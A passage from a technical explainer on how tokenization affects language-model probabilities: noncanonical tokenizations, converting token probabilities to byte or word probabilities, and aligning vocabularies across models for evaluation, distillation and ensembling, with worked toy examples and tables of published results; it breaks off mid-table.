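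Pohl and colleagues sum the probabilities of 1,000 different sequences, without random weights. They include every sequence that splits one canonical token in two, then add others at random until they reach 1,000. The sum is always a lower bound on the total probability, however many sequences it includes. This method is also faster, because the model only has to score the sequences, not generate them.

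They used this bound to check importance sampling with the same number of draws, leaving the canonical tokenization out of both. The sampled estimate was below the bound for 52% to 83% of the strings, depending on the model and dataset. An estimate can be right on average but too low most of the time if occasional high values offset the many low ones. In the "cab" example, the probabilities of the three noncanonical sequences add up to 0.02. If a draw of the canonical token counts as zero, a single draw gives 0 69% of the time and at least 0.04 otherwise.

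### The gains in question answering

Geh and colleagues reported that adding noncanonical tokenizations also makes models more accurate on multiple-choice questions. They estimated the marginal probability of each answer and chose the answer with the highest estimate. Average accuracy across three benchmarks rose by 1.5 percentage points for Llama 2, 0.7 for Gemma and 2.2 for Mamba.

These gains don't come from the true sum. In the same paper, the estimate approached the canonical probability as the number of draws grew, so a fully converged estimate should choose nearly the same answers as the canonical score. The improvement appeared before that point. Geh and colleagues treated the number of draws as a setting and picked the value with the best accuracy on a separate set of questions:

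| Benchmark | Model | Draws | Canonical accuracy | Accuracy with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Mamba | 1 | 16.6% | 22.3% |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 | 7 | 30.8% | 33.1% |
| HellaSwag | Gemma | 256 | 54.7% | 55.8% |
| HellaSwag | Mamba | 256 | 32.4% | 31.6% |

The largest gain came from a single draw, which gives a very noisy estimate. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so 22.3% is still below the 25% expected from guessing. When a model scores below chance, adding noise to its choices tends to raise its accuracy toward chance, which could account for much of Mamba's gain. It can't explain the gain for Llama 2, which was already above 25%.

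A second experiment weighted the canonical and noncanonical probabilities separately. Llama 2 reached 34.0% on OpenBookQA with a weight of only 0.02 on the canonical part. This is some evidence that noncanonical sequences contain information about the right answer, but a score weighted this way is no longer the probability of a string.

Pohl and colleagues tested the noncanonical part alone on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. The canonical score was more accurate in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For Gemma 3 27B on ARC, the canonical score reached 93.4%. The noncanonical part reached 81.1% when estimated with their sum and 52.8% when estimated with importance sampling, a 28-point difference that comes from the estimation method. Both Llama 2 models did better with the noncanonical part on medical questions, by up to 4.1 points, which is a small difference on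 250 questions.

For comparing models, tuning the number of draws has the same drawback as using PMI only on the benchmarks where it helps.

### When the gap can change a ranking

A gap of 0.5% in every model leaves the ranking as it is. The order can change only if the gaps differ by more than the canonical scores do. Suppose model X scores 1.000 bits per byte and model Y scores 1.003:

| | Canonical | Gap | Marginal |
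|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.000 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| Model Y | 1.003 | 0.5% | 0.998 |

Y now comes first. If the two canonical scores had been 1% apart, gaps of this size could not have reversed them.

In the earlier comparison of 18 models on WikiText-2, the converted losses of Gemma 3 27B and Mixtral 8x7B are 1.1% apart. Their order would not change if their gaps differed by half a percentage point, but it could if they differed by 1.76 points, as the gaps of GPT-2 and BLOOM do on speech transcripts. GPT-2 and BLOOM keep their order on those transcripts because their canonical scores are about 12% apart.

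The choice between two answers depends on the canonical share of each. In the Canberra example, the models gave " Sydney" 0.35 and " Canberra" 0.30. If 0.30 were only the canonical probability and " Sydney" had no other tokenizations, " Canberra" would be the more probable answer whenever its canonical share was below 0.30/0.35 ≈ 86%. A share that low is very unlikely for a common city name, but for a name like "Urabi" it is within the range that Chirkova and colleagues measured.

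### Setting noncanonical sequences to zero

Vieira and colleagues propose the opposite remedy. The training text contains only canonical sequences, so they treat probability on any other sequences as an error. They reassign it to canonical sequences instead of adding it to the string's score.

Their global method divides the probability of every canonical sequence by Z, the share of the model's total probability that is on canonical sequences. This keeps the ratios between canonical sequences unchanged, but estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Their local method works one token at a time. In the "cab" example, it sets the probability of "b" after "ca" to zero, because the tokenizer would have merged the two, and rescales the other next-token probabilities. This takes little computation, but it changes the ratios between canonical sequences.

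They prove that neither method can make the model a worse fit to canonical text. On two test sets, the cost in bits per string fell slightly:

| Text | Model | Original | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | GPT-2 small | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 |
| Penn Treebank | Llama 3.1 8B | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| WikiText | GPT-2 small | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
| WikiText | Llama 3.1 8B | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

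The global method saves −log₂ Z bits on every string, whatever its length. For Llama 3.1 8B the saving is 1.4 bits, so only about 38% of the texts the model generates are canonical from beginning to end. The gaps on ordinary English can still be small, because a single unusual split anywhere in a long text makes the whole sequence noncanonical. Geh and colleagues found that most of the noncanonical texts their models generated were not in English, and that many were code.

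The saving is constant within a model, so the global method never changes which of two strings the model assigns a higher probability. It can change a comparison between models, because the saving ranges from about 0.8 to 1.9 bits per string across the six models tested.

Vieira and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 with the local rule built in, hoping to free some of the network's capacity for other uses. On the Penn Treebank, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the small model's loss from about 201 bits per string to 143.7, and fine-tuning with the rule reduced it to 143.6. They suggest that training a model with the rule from the start might help more.

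The two remedies differ most on rare words. The marginal probability of "Hypnopaturist" is 2,500 times its canonical probability. The global method would multiply the canonical probability by 1/Z, the same factor it uses for every string, which is about 2.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The marginal probability is the right score for a model that generates text freely, because it is the rate at which that model writes the word. The canonical-only score describes a modified model, and Vieira and colleagues warn that the modification may harm rare or unconventional spellings.

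## Can token probabilities be converted into byte, character or word probabilities?

The scores described so far each give one number for a complete answer. Comparing two models at each step within an answer requires predictions over the same units, and bytes are the natural choice because any text can be written in them. But next-token probabilities can't be converted directly into next-byte probabilities, because a model's prediction depends on where the last token of the prompt ends.

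### The prompt-ending problem

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, demonstrate this with GPT-2 and a proverb. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model assigns the token " one" a probability of 0.98 and completes the proverb. If the prompt ends with a space, the probability of "one" drops to 5 in 10 million, and the greedy continuation begins "ills of the world". The surprisal of the expected word rises from 0.03 bits to 20.9 bits, although the prompt and word together spell the same text in both cases.

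GPT-2's tokens usually include the space before a word, so its training text almost never contained a separate space token followed by "one". More generally, where a token ends carries information about what comes next. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with three tokens, "A", "B" and "AA". The tokenizer merges two neighbouring A's into "AA", so the token "A" is never followed by another A. A model trained on these tokens learns to give a second A zero probability after the prompt "A", even if half of the A's in the original text are followed by another A.

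The harness described earlier moves trailing spaces to the front of the answer, but that doesn't help when a prompt ends inside a word. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, found that OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", but gives " world" 0.03 after "Hello" alone. The model is therefore about 60 times as likely to produce "world" when the prompt stops before the word as it is to finish the word when the prompt stops partway through. The same problem arises in code, where prompts often end in the middle of a name, and in Chinese and Japanese, where a token can span several words, so a prompt that ends with a complete word can still end inside a token.

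A common fix is token healing, which deletes the last token of the prompt and then allows only tokens that start with the deleted text. For the proverb, it deletes the lone space and recovers " one". It fails on "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "Hello" + "," + " wor" + "l". Token healing deletes "l", but the most probable token that fits is "l" again, and the model produces "Hello, worlwide".

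### Prefix probability

A proper conversion starts from the prefix probability of a string, which is the probability that the model's output begins with that string, whatever follows. The probability of the next piece of text is then a ratio:

p(next text x | string s) = prefix probability of s followed by x / prefix probability of s

The probability that the output is exactly s, and then stops, is smaller:

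p(exactly s) = prefix probability of s × p(end | s)

Prefix and exact probabilities differ most when one answer is the beginning of another. Suppose a question offers both " Melbourne" and " Melbourne, Victoria" as options. In the earlier example, both models gave " Melbourne" a probability of 0.15 and continued with ", Victoria" half of the time. The prefix probabilities are therefore 0.15 and 0.075. The shorter answer would score higher under any model, because every output that begins with the longer answer also begins with the shorter one. If the models stop after " Melbourne" the other half of the time, the exact probabilities are both 0.075. An evaluator who wants to treat such options fairly therefore has to score the end symbol too.

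The chain-rule product over a string's canonical tokens can be a poor estimate of its prefix probability, because it leaves out tokens that extend past the end of the string. In model A, the canonical probability of " Can" is 0, but its prefix probability is 0.50, because three of the cities begin with it. The prefix probability of " Can" is also 0.50 in model B, so the two models agree on this measure.

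### Summing over a covering

Vieira and colleagues compute a string's prefix probability by adding the probabilities of a set of token sequences, which they call the string's covering. Each sequence spells out the string and ends with the token that completes it, though that token may run past the end of the string. The covering is finite because it includes no sequence that continues after completing the string. Any output that begins with the string starts with exactly one member of the covering, so the sum counts each output once.

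For "Hello, worl", the covering under GPT-2 contains 36,608 sequences. The sequence "Hello" + "," + " world" has 98.2% of the total probability, and the one that ends in " worldwide" has 0.7%. Most of the others have almost none. To get the probability that the next character is "d", the program adds up the probabilities of the sequences in the covering for "Hello, world" and divides by the total for "Hello, worl", which gives a result close to 1.

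The six-token vocabulary from the discussion of noncanonical tokenizations is small enough to do the whole calculation by hand. With the same probabilities as before, the coverings of "ca" and "cab" are:

| String | Covering | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| "ca" | cab (0.200), ca (0.040), c + a (0.010), c + ab (0.005) | 0.255 |
| "cab" | cab (0.200), ca + b (0.010), c + ab (0.005), c + a + b (0.005) | 0.220 |

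The probability that "b" follows "ca" is therefore 0.220 / 0.255 ≈ 0.86. Tokenizing "ca" as a single token and looking up the next token's probability would give only 0.25, because most of the probability of "cab" is on a token that extends past the end of the prompt.

The covering can grow exponentially with the length of the string, so Vieira and colleagues usually approximate the sum with a beam search. Their program reads the string one byte at a time and keeps only the K most probable groups of token sequences. Sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token belong to the same group. The running time then grows linearly with the string's length.

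### Counting only canonical sequences

Phan et al. and Hayase et al. avoid the exponential growth by leaving out noncanonical sequences. Like the proposal to set the probability of those sequences to zero, both methods treat any probability the model gives them as an error. Both groups call their results exact, which is true if the model itself gives noncanonical sequences no probability.

In the toy example, "c" + "a" and "c" + "ab" are noncanonical because the tokenizer would have produced "ca" and "cab". Excluding them lowers the sum for "ca" to 0.240 and the sum for "cab" to 0.200, which changes their ratio from 0.86 to 0.83. The difference is usually smaller for ordinary words, but for a name such as "Hypnopaturist", whether the sum includes noncanonical tokenizations matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

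Phan and colleagues search for the sequences from right to left. Once the last token is fixed, the text before it must have its own canonical tokenization, so only one candidate remains for everything earlier. For "ca", the last token starts either at "c" or at "a":

1. If it starts at "c", there is no text before it, and "ca" and "cab" both fit.
2. If it starts at "a", the text before it is "c", and the candidates are "c" + "a" and "c" + "ab". The program tokenizes the text of each, finds a different sequence, and rejects both.

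The search works in this form for byte-pair encoding because the tokenizer is deterministic. Once the program has the sequences for one prefix, it updates them for each new byte instead of starting again. Phan and colleagues tested the result on a three-step Markov chain, an artificial source in which each letter depends only on the three before it. They trained a transformer on tokenized text from this source. The transformer's direct next-token predictions were badly off, but the converted probabilities closely matched those of the source. This is a stronger check than a benchmark because the source's true probabilities are known.

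Hayase and colleagues use a further property of byte-pair encoding. A sequence is canonical whenever every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so their program can check each new token against only the one before it. They also use the fact that the tokenizer never has to look more than a fixed distance ahead. Text further from the end than that has only one possible tokenization, and the alternatives form a small set of branches near the end. (Rules that split text before merging, such as those for contractions and digits, can add branches, which the program keeps until later bytes settle the question.)

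They estimated how many tokens a model has to process for the average 100-character piece of text under each method. The pieces started at random points, so about 80% ended in the middle of a word:

| Method | Sequences counted | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokenization, no correction | one | 23.51 |
| Vieira and colleagues, full covering | all | 2.12 × 10³⁰ |
| Phan and colleagues | canonical | 72.99 |
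| Phan and colleagues, reusing shared beginnings | canonical | 25.61 |
| Hayase and colleagues | canonical | 24.24 |

The beam search is not in the table, but Hayase and colleagues compared it with their method separately. With the narrowest possible beam, the search generated bytes at about the same speed as their method but took 8.6 times as long to process a prompt. The method of Phan and colleagues took 2.7 times as long as that of Hayase and colleagues to generate the same number of bytes.

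The faster methods are less general. The pairwise check is valid for byte-pair encoding but not for two other common types of tokenizer, Unigram and WordPiece. All of the methods need the model's full next-token distribution, so they don't work with commercial interfaces that return only text or a few top tokens.

### How accurate the converted probabilities are

Hayase and colleagues measured the effect of the correction on next-character prediction in English and Chinese, using 100,000 documents in each language. The English prompts stopped at random characters, and OLMo2-1B predicted the next character. For Chinese, they used Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

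| Method | Bits per character, English | Accuracy, English | Bits per character, Chinese | Accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenize the prompt as it stands | 6.94 | 29.5% | 5.47 | 32.8% |
| Token healing | – | 71.6% | – | 49.2% |
| Canonical byte conversion | 0.87 | 81.6% | 3.43 | 52.7% |
| Original model, next-token prediction | 0.85 | – | 3.50 | – |

Without a correction, the English score is close to the 8 bits of a uniform guess over all bytes. The correction brings it close to the model's score on whole tokens. The small differences in the last two rows don't show that conversion made one model worse and the other better, because the token scores were measured at slightly different positions and rely on an average token length from a separate sample.

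Vieira and colleagues tested their beam search on the first 4,000 bytes of a WikiText test set. They had no exact values to compare with, so they used a beam of 128 as the reference and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Beam size K | Distance from K = 128, per byte | Bytes per second | Bits per byte |
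|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00016 | 36.0 | 0.533 |
| 8 | 0.00004 | 26.7 | 0.532 |
| 64 | 0.00002 | 5.9 | 0.532 |
| 128 | – | 3.0 | 0.532 |

Increasing the beam size (K) beyond 8 brought little useful gain in accuracy. Smaller beams lose more probability because every sequence that the program drops lowers the sum. A prefix probability from a beam is therefore a lower bound, but a next-byte probability is a ratio of two such sums, so it can be too high or too low. The loss also differs between models. With K = 2, the error for phi-4 (14 billion parameters) was about four times that of Llama 3.1 8B, but with K = 8 the two errors were equal. Vieira and colleagues expect the method to need much larger beams for models trained with random tokenizations, such as those that use BPE dropout. If so, giving every model the same small beam would put those models at a disadvantage.

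The bits per byte are harder to interpret. The conversion lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on this passage by about 19% from its canonical 0.66, and the other three models' scores by 16% to 18%. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to the probability of noncanonical sequences, which their sum includes. But a reduction of about 0.13 bits per byte is roughly 500 bits over 4,000 bytes, which would leave the canonical tokenization with only about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the passage's probability. Chirkova and colleagues measured gaps of mostly around 0.5% on longer and more varied text.

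WikiText's unusual formatting could partly explain the gain, since it already produced a large gap for GPT-2. Hayase and colleagues report near-equal scores, but their method leaves out the sequences that would produce the gain, so their results don't contradict it. Still, the gain is much larger than earlier estimates and comes from one short passage, so it should be tested on other text before anyone uses it to rank models.

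Converting token probabilities to byte probabilities mostly has little effect on benchmark scores. When Phan and colleagues tested three models with about seven billion parameters on MMLU, the token and byte scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Scores differed more on tests in which the model writes its answer. CodeLlama2-7b solved 32.3% of the HumanEval programming problems with tokens and 28.7% with bytes. The most probable next byte doesn't always lead to the most probable next token, so the two versions can write different text even if their distributions are the same. The conversion helps when prompts stop in the middle of a token, and Phan and colleagues report an 18% improvement on a test of filling gaps in code.

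### Word probabilities and leading spaces

Researchers who study reading want the probability of a word, and so do many who evaluate factual knowledge. The obvious method is to multiply the probabilities of the word's tokens. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) shows that this is correct for some tokenizers but wrong for most current ones.

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens gives the correct word probability if the tokenizer marks the end of each word, for example by attaching the space after it. The last token then shows that the word is over. GPT models, Pythia and Mistral instead mark the beginning of a word by attaching the space before it. After their token " Can", the word may be complete or may continue in the next token.

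Multiplying Model B's token probabilities gives the five cities a total probability of 1. It also gives the word "Can" a probability of 0.50, although B never outputs that word on its own. The six word probabilities add up to 1.50, so they can't all be right.

The correction adds two factors:

p(word | context) = p(word's tokens | context) × p(new word starts | context and word) / p(new word starts | context)

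To compute each factor, the program adds up the next-token probabilities of the end symbol and all tokens that begin a word. After " Can", model B gives these tokens a probability of 0, so the corrected probability of "Can" is 0. After " Canberra", we assume that the name is complete and the factor is 1, so the probability of "Canberra" stays at 0.30. The denominator matters when the last word of the context could still continue. If a model gave 2% of its probability to tokens that lengthen "is", such as "olated", the probability of each possible next word would have to be divided by 0.98, because we already know that "is" has ended.

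The model already computes the distributions that both factors come from, so the correction needs no further runs. It needs a fixed rule for what counts as a word, including how to treat punctuation, and a tokenizer that handles each word separately. Like the canonical byte methods, the formula assumes that noncanonical sequences have zero probability. If they don't, the program also has to add the probabilities of the word's other tokenizations.

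Over a whole text, the correction almost disappears because the numerator for one word is the denominator for the next, so the factors cancel everywhere except at the two ends. Word-level perplexity on a long document therefore barely changes, but the probability of a single word can change noticeably. This matters for tests of individual facts, which depend on single-word probabilities. An evaluator who skips the correction may compare a word probability from one model with something closer to a prefix probability from another.

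Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier studies with the corrected formula, one on sentence comprehension and one on how efficiently languages assign lengths to words. The correction changed the measured quantities by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions of both studies held. Pimentel and Meister note that Oh and Schuler pointed out the same problem concurrently in 2024 and proposed a similar correction.

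### Comparing two models byte by byte

Once an experimenter has converted both models, each predicts one of 256 bytes or the end of the text. The outcomes are the same for every model, which is what KL divergence requires. (Chat models have other special tokens, such as those that separate speakers, and someone has to decide which of these correspond.)

The conversion removes the disagreement between models A and B. Both now give " Canberra" the same probabilities, byte by byte:

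| Byte | space | C | a | n | b | e | r | r | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The KL divergence between A and B is 0 at every position, whereas pairing their tokens by spelling made it infinite. When two models disagree, the divergence also shows where. For example, the earlier variant of model B that moves almost all of Canberra's probability to Canterbury agrees with A up to " Can", but then gives "b" 0.02 and "t" 0.82, where A gives them 0.60 and 0.24. The divergence of A from the variant is 2.52 bits at that byte and 0 at the others. A reaches that byte half of the time, so it contributes 1.26 bits on average, which equals the divergence over the five complete city names.

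In general, the divergence over complete strings equals the sum of the divergences at every byte position, weighted by how often the first model generates each preceding text.

Converting to bytes also doesn't stop strings that begin alike from sharing probability. Before the conversion, only B wrote " Canberra" under greedy decoding. Now both models do, because "C" is more probable than "S" after the space, but the answer still depends on which other cities start with "Can".

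Hayase and colleagues combined Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo2-1B and Llama 3.2-1B by averaging their next-byte probabilities. The combined model beat the best of the three on five of seven tasks. It scored 71.9% on completing factual statements from Wikidata, compared with 68.9% for the best single model. Averaging the probabilities of unrelated outcomes would be unlikely to produce such gains, so the result is indirect evidence that the converted distributions refer to the same outcomes.

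### Conversion in a single run

The methods above sometimes have to run the model on more than one token sequence. For large collections of text, Marathe and colleagues use a conversion that needs less computation because it runs the model only on the canonical sequence. Their example is "Tiramisu", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "T" + "iram" + "isu". Suppose that after "iram" the model gives "isu" a probability of 0.5, and "isk" and "is" 0.125 each. The conversion finds the probability that the next byte is "i" by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that start with "i". The result is correct apart from any probability the model gives to noncanonical tokenizations of the text so far.

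The third byte's probability is harder to compute. After "is", the text can continue within the token "isu" or "isk", or the token can be "is", followed by another token. Finding out what follows the token "is" would take another run of the model, so the conversion that avoids extra runs ignores that case and rescales the other two. This gives "u" a probability of 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.80. The true value depends on how often "u" comes first after the token "is", and lies between 0.67 and 0.83. It is probably near the lower end if the tokenizer normally merges "is" and "u" into "isu". This conversion is therefore exact only for the first byte of each token, and the errors fall in different places for models with different tokenizers.

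Marathe and colleagues also give an exact version, which adds a symbol for the end of a token. The three continuations of "is" then become "u" (0.667), "k" (0.167) and "end of token" (0.167), which together account for all the probability. They designed this version for training a byte-level model to imitate one token-level model, and it works well for that. It is not suitable for comparing A with B, because the new symbol depends on the tokenizer. After " Can", B would give "end of token" a probability of 1 and A would give it 0, although both predict the same text.

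### Averages over bytes

Even an exact conversion produces many predictions that are almost certain. Seven of the nine bytes of " Canberra" have a probability of 1 in both models, and all the uncertainty is at "C" and "b". Next-character accuracy, such as the 81.6% for OLMo2-1B, is high partly because it includes the ends of words that the model has already identified.

An average over bytes can therefore make a large difference in knowledge look small. The mean next-byte probability over " Canberra" is 0.90 in models A and B and 0.84 in the variant that gives Canterbury a higher probability than Canberra, yet the probability of the whole name falls from 0.30 to 0.01. Summing the negative base-2 log probabilities of the bytes instead gives 1.74 bits for A and B and 6.64 bits for the variant.

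## Can the vocabularies themselves be aligned?

Converting two models to bytes replaces both vocabularies with a third. Researchers have also tried to keep the tokens and match one vocabulary to the other, usually for distillation or ensembling. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's probabilities, while ensembling combines several models' next-token probabilities to generate one text. Both require the models to predict the same outcomes from the same point in the text. *ACTD* (2026), a distillation method, therefore pairs up both the positions in the two token sequences (sequence alignment) and the outcomes (vocabulary alignment).

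An evaluator could use these methods to compare what two models have learned. Models A and B provide a simple check. Both assign the same probability to any given string, so a sound comparison should find no difference between them.

### Keeping only the shared tokens

The simplest method keeps only the tokens that all the models have. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) used it for LAMA, an early test of factual knowledge. LAMA turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and ranks these shared tokens by the probability the model gives them. The main score is the fraction of facts for which the right token ranks first.

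The six models in the study had very different vocabularies, from about 30,000 entries for BERT to about 800,000 for ELMo. Petroni and colleagues reasoned that a larger vocabulary makes it harder for the right token to rank first, so they had every model rank only the tokens that all six shared. There were about 21,000 of these, roughly 70% of BERT's entries and 3% of ELMo's.

They also left out every fact whose answer takes more than one token. Longer answers would have required extra settings, such as length normalization, which they thought would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. This narrowed the test. In one of LAMA's four sources, they dropped two of the five relations because most of the answers were too long.

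This restriction tends to favour short, frequent answers, and mostly English ones if the tokenizers learned mostly from English. A string usually becomes a single token only if it is common in the tokenizer's training text, and it enters the shared set only if every tokenizer has it. The set therefore includes " Paris" but not a name like "Urabi". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) adds that ranking tokens within a vocabulary is unfair across languages, because the candidate sets can be very different.

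Frequent answers are also easier. BERT-large did better on LAMA when the answer appeared more often in its training text, but the frequency of the fact's subject made no such difference. On T-REx, a set of 34,039 facts from Wikidata, Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ranks answers by how often they are correct for the same relation in the test data. The baseline got 22.0% of the facts right, compared with 32.3% for BERT-large and 31.1% for BERT-base. The other four models did worse than the baseline. A model can therefore score fairly well on such facts by learning which answers are common.

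The shared vocabulary also depends on which models are compared. When *CoLAKE* (2020) ran LAMA on another group of models, the shared vocabulary had only about 18,000 tokens. Adding a model to the comparison can therefore change the other models' scores.

LAMA uses only ranks. An evaluator who wants probabilities has to renormalize them, dividing each shared token's probability by the total for all shared tokens. The original vocabularies of A and B share only " Sydney" and " Melbourne", so the right answer drops out altogether. In the earlier variant where A's vocabulary also contains " Can", the two models have three tokens in common:

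| Shared token | A | A, renormalized | B | B, renormalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Sydney" | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| " Melbourne" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| " Can" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Renormalizing discards half of A's probability and none of B's. A's probability for " Sydney" then looks twice as high as B's, although both models give that string 0.35. Using ranks instead doesn't fix this, because " Sydney" ranks first in A and second in B.

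The same problem affects distillation. *CSD* (2026) describes GOLD, a method that directly compares teacher and student probabilities for tokens with identical spelling. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict matching methods can suppress tokens that are essential to a task but missing from the shared vocabulary.

Some ensembles avoid discarding tokens by using the union of the vocabularies. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which assigns zero probability to every token a model lacks. The average of A and B then gives " Canberra" 0.15, " Canterbury" 0.06, " Canning" 0.04 and " Can" 0.25. These add up to 0.50, the correct probability that the text begins with " Can", so the average can be used to choose the next piece of text. However, the two distributions still can't be usefully compared,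 because the zeros make the KL divergence between A and B infinite, as they do when tokens are paired by spelling.

### Mapping tokens by their spelling

A less strict method pairs tokens that are spelled similarly. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, use it in FuseLLM, which trains one model on the probabilities of several others. They measure similarity by edit distance, the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. FuseLLM aligns two models in two steps:

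1. It aligns the two token sequences for the same text, choosing the alignment with the lowest total editing cost.
2. At each aligned position, it moves the probability of every token to the token with the smallest edit distance in the other vocabulary.

In the paper's example, one tokenizer produces "gets" where the other has "get", and the method pairs the two. It also moves the probability of 0.03 that one model gives "immediately" to "immediate". An earlier method that required exact matches would have ignored that probability and, at the position of "get" and "gets", replaced the whole distribution with one that gives a single token a probability of 1.

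These matches preserve some of the meaning, but the method has no way to check for that. In the original vocabularies of A and B, the nearest tokens are:

| Direction | Token | Nearest token in the other vocabulary | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | " Canberra" | "berra" | 4 |
| A to B | " Canterbury" | "terbury" | 4 |
| B to A | " Can" | " Canning" | 4 |

Mapping A's tokens to B's moves the 0.30 probability of " Canberra" to "berra", which B never predicts right after the prompt. Mapping B's tokens to A's moves the entire 0.50 probability of " Can" to " Canning", which has a probability of only 0.08 in A.

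Real vocabularies are much larger and usually contain closer matches, but closer matches can cause worse errors. Suppose a model gives " Iran" a probability of 0.90 after "Tehran is the capital of". The other vocabulary splits " Iran" into " Ir" and "an" but has " Iraq" as a single token. " Iraq" is one edit from " Iran" and " Ir" is two, so unless another token is equally close, the mapping assigns the 0.90 to " Iraq", which is the wrong answer. Years have the same problem, since " 1914" and " 1915" also differ by one character.

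Wan and colleagues call the errors from edit-distance matching negligible. Their evidence is the performance of the models they trained, all based on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters:

| Training | Reasoning | Common sense | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same texts, no other models | 40.44 | 63.86 | 14.83 |
| FuseLLM, exact matches only | 41.57 | 64.24 | 15.49 |
| FuseLLM, edit distance | 41.75 | 64.56 | 15.56 |

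Edit distance did slightly better on all three benchmarks, so the extra matches probably helped more than they hurt. But exact matching accounts for most of FuseLLM's gain on reasoning and code. The scores don't measure how many matches were wrong.

Other results suggest that the choice of matches matters. *FuseChat* (2024) matched tokens from the two vocabularies by how often they line up in real text, and this consistently did better than both exact matching and edit distance. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) tested edit-distance mapping in an ensemble of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. With everything mapped to Qwen's vocabulary, the ensemble averaged 59.5 on seven benchmarks, just above its best member's 59.3. With everything mapped to Llama's, it did worse on average than its individual members. A comparison of two models shouldn't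 depend on which vocabulary the evaluator maps to.

The correct mapping from A to B would give the token " Can" the combined probability of all three names that start with it, which matches B's 0.50. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) presents algorithms for this kind of conversion between byte-pair vocabularies. If the target vocabulary is a subset of the model's own, the result is exact and each token takes only a fixed number of model runs. For other pairs, the paper gives a lossless method that takes more computation and an approximate one that is faster. Like the conversion to bytes, these algorithms calculate the probability that the model produces a token's text, so they don't depend on similar spelling.

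### Comparing only the shape of two distributions

Another group of methods doesn't try to match tokens at all. Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, sort each model's next-token probabilities from highest to lowest and compare them rank by rank. They add zeros to the shorter list and sum the absolute differences. For the first token after the Australian prompt, this gives:

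| Rank | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | " Sydney", 0.35 | " Can", 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2 | " Canberra", 0.30 | " Sydney", 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | " Melbourne", 0.15 | " Melbourne", 0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | " Canterbury", 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | " Canning", 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 0.40 |

The method gives a distance of 0.40 between models that make the same predictions. It can also give a distance of 0 between models that contradict each other, because sorting removes the information about which token has which probability. For example, if one model gives " Canberra" 0.90 and " Sydney" 0.10, and another gives " Sydney" 0.90 and " Canberra" 0.10, both sorted lists are 0.90 and 0.10.

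Boizard and colleagues derive their formula from optimal transport, which measures the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between outcomes. This requires a cost for moving probability between each pair of tokens. They assume no relation between the vocabularies and set every cost to 1. Taken literally, equal costs would make all pairs of distributions equally far apart, but the formula they use gives the smallest total difference that any one-to-one pairing of the tokens could produce. Better costs would make " Canberra" closer to " Can" than to " Sydney", but setting them requires the token mapping that this method was meant to avoid.

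The positions don't match either. The method pairs the two models' steps by number, first with first and second with second, until the shorter sequence ends. On the answer " Canberra", A's second step predicts what follows the name, while B's second step predicts "berra". In a longer text, the paired steps can be several words apart.

The method still helps in distillation. Boizard and colleagues paired each of two teachers with seven billion parameters with each of three students with 350 to 560 million. They compared students trained only on the teacher's written answers with students that also learned from the sorted probabilities. On average, adding the sorted probabilities raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, from 72.0 to 74.3, and the score on a summarization test from 26.1 to 27.1.

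The students learned the right tokens from the teacher's answers, so the sorted probabilities only had to show how confident the teacher was. An evaluator who uses the sorted probabilities alone learns only how confident each model is. This could support a claim that two models are equally confident, but only if their tokens cover similar amounts of text.

### Comparing spans of text

Two models' probabilities can also be compared wherever both tokenizers place a boundary. The 2025 distillation paper that tested the ensembles above uses a version of this called approximate likelihood matching (ALM). ALM tokenizes the text with both tokenizers, finds the shortest spans that begin and end at a boundary in both, and multiplies each model's token probabilities within each span.

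For example, suppose that models E and F score the text " lives in New York" after someone's name:

| Span | Tokens in E | Probability in E | Tokens in F | Probability in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " lives" | " lives" | 0.10 | " live" + "s" | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 |
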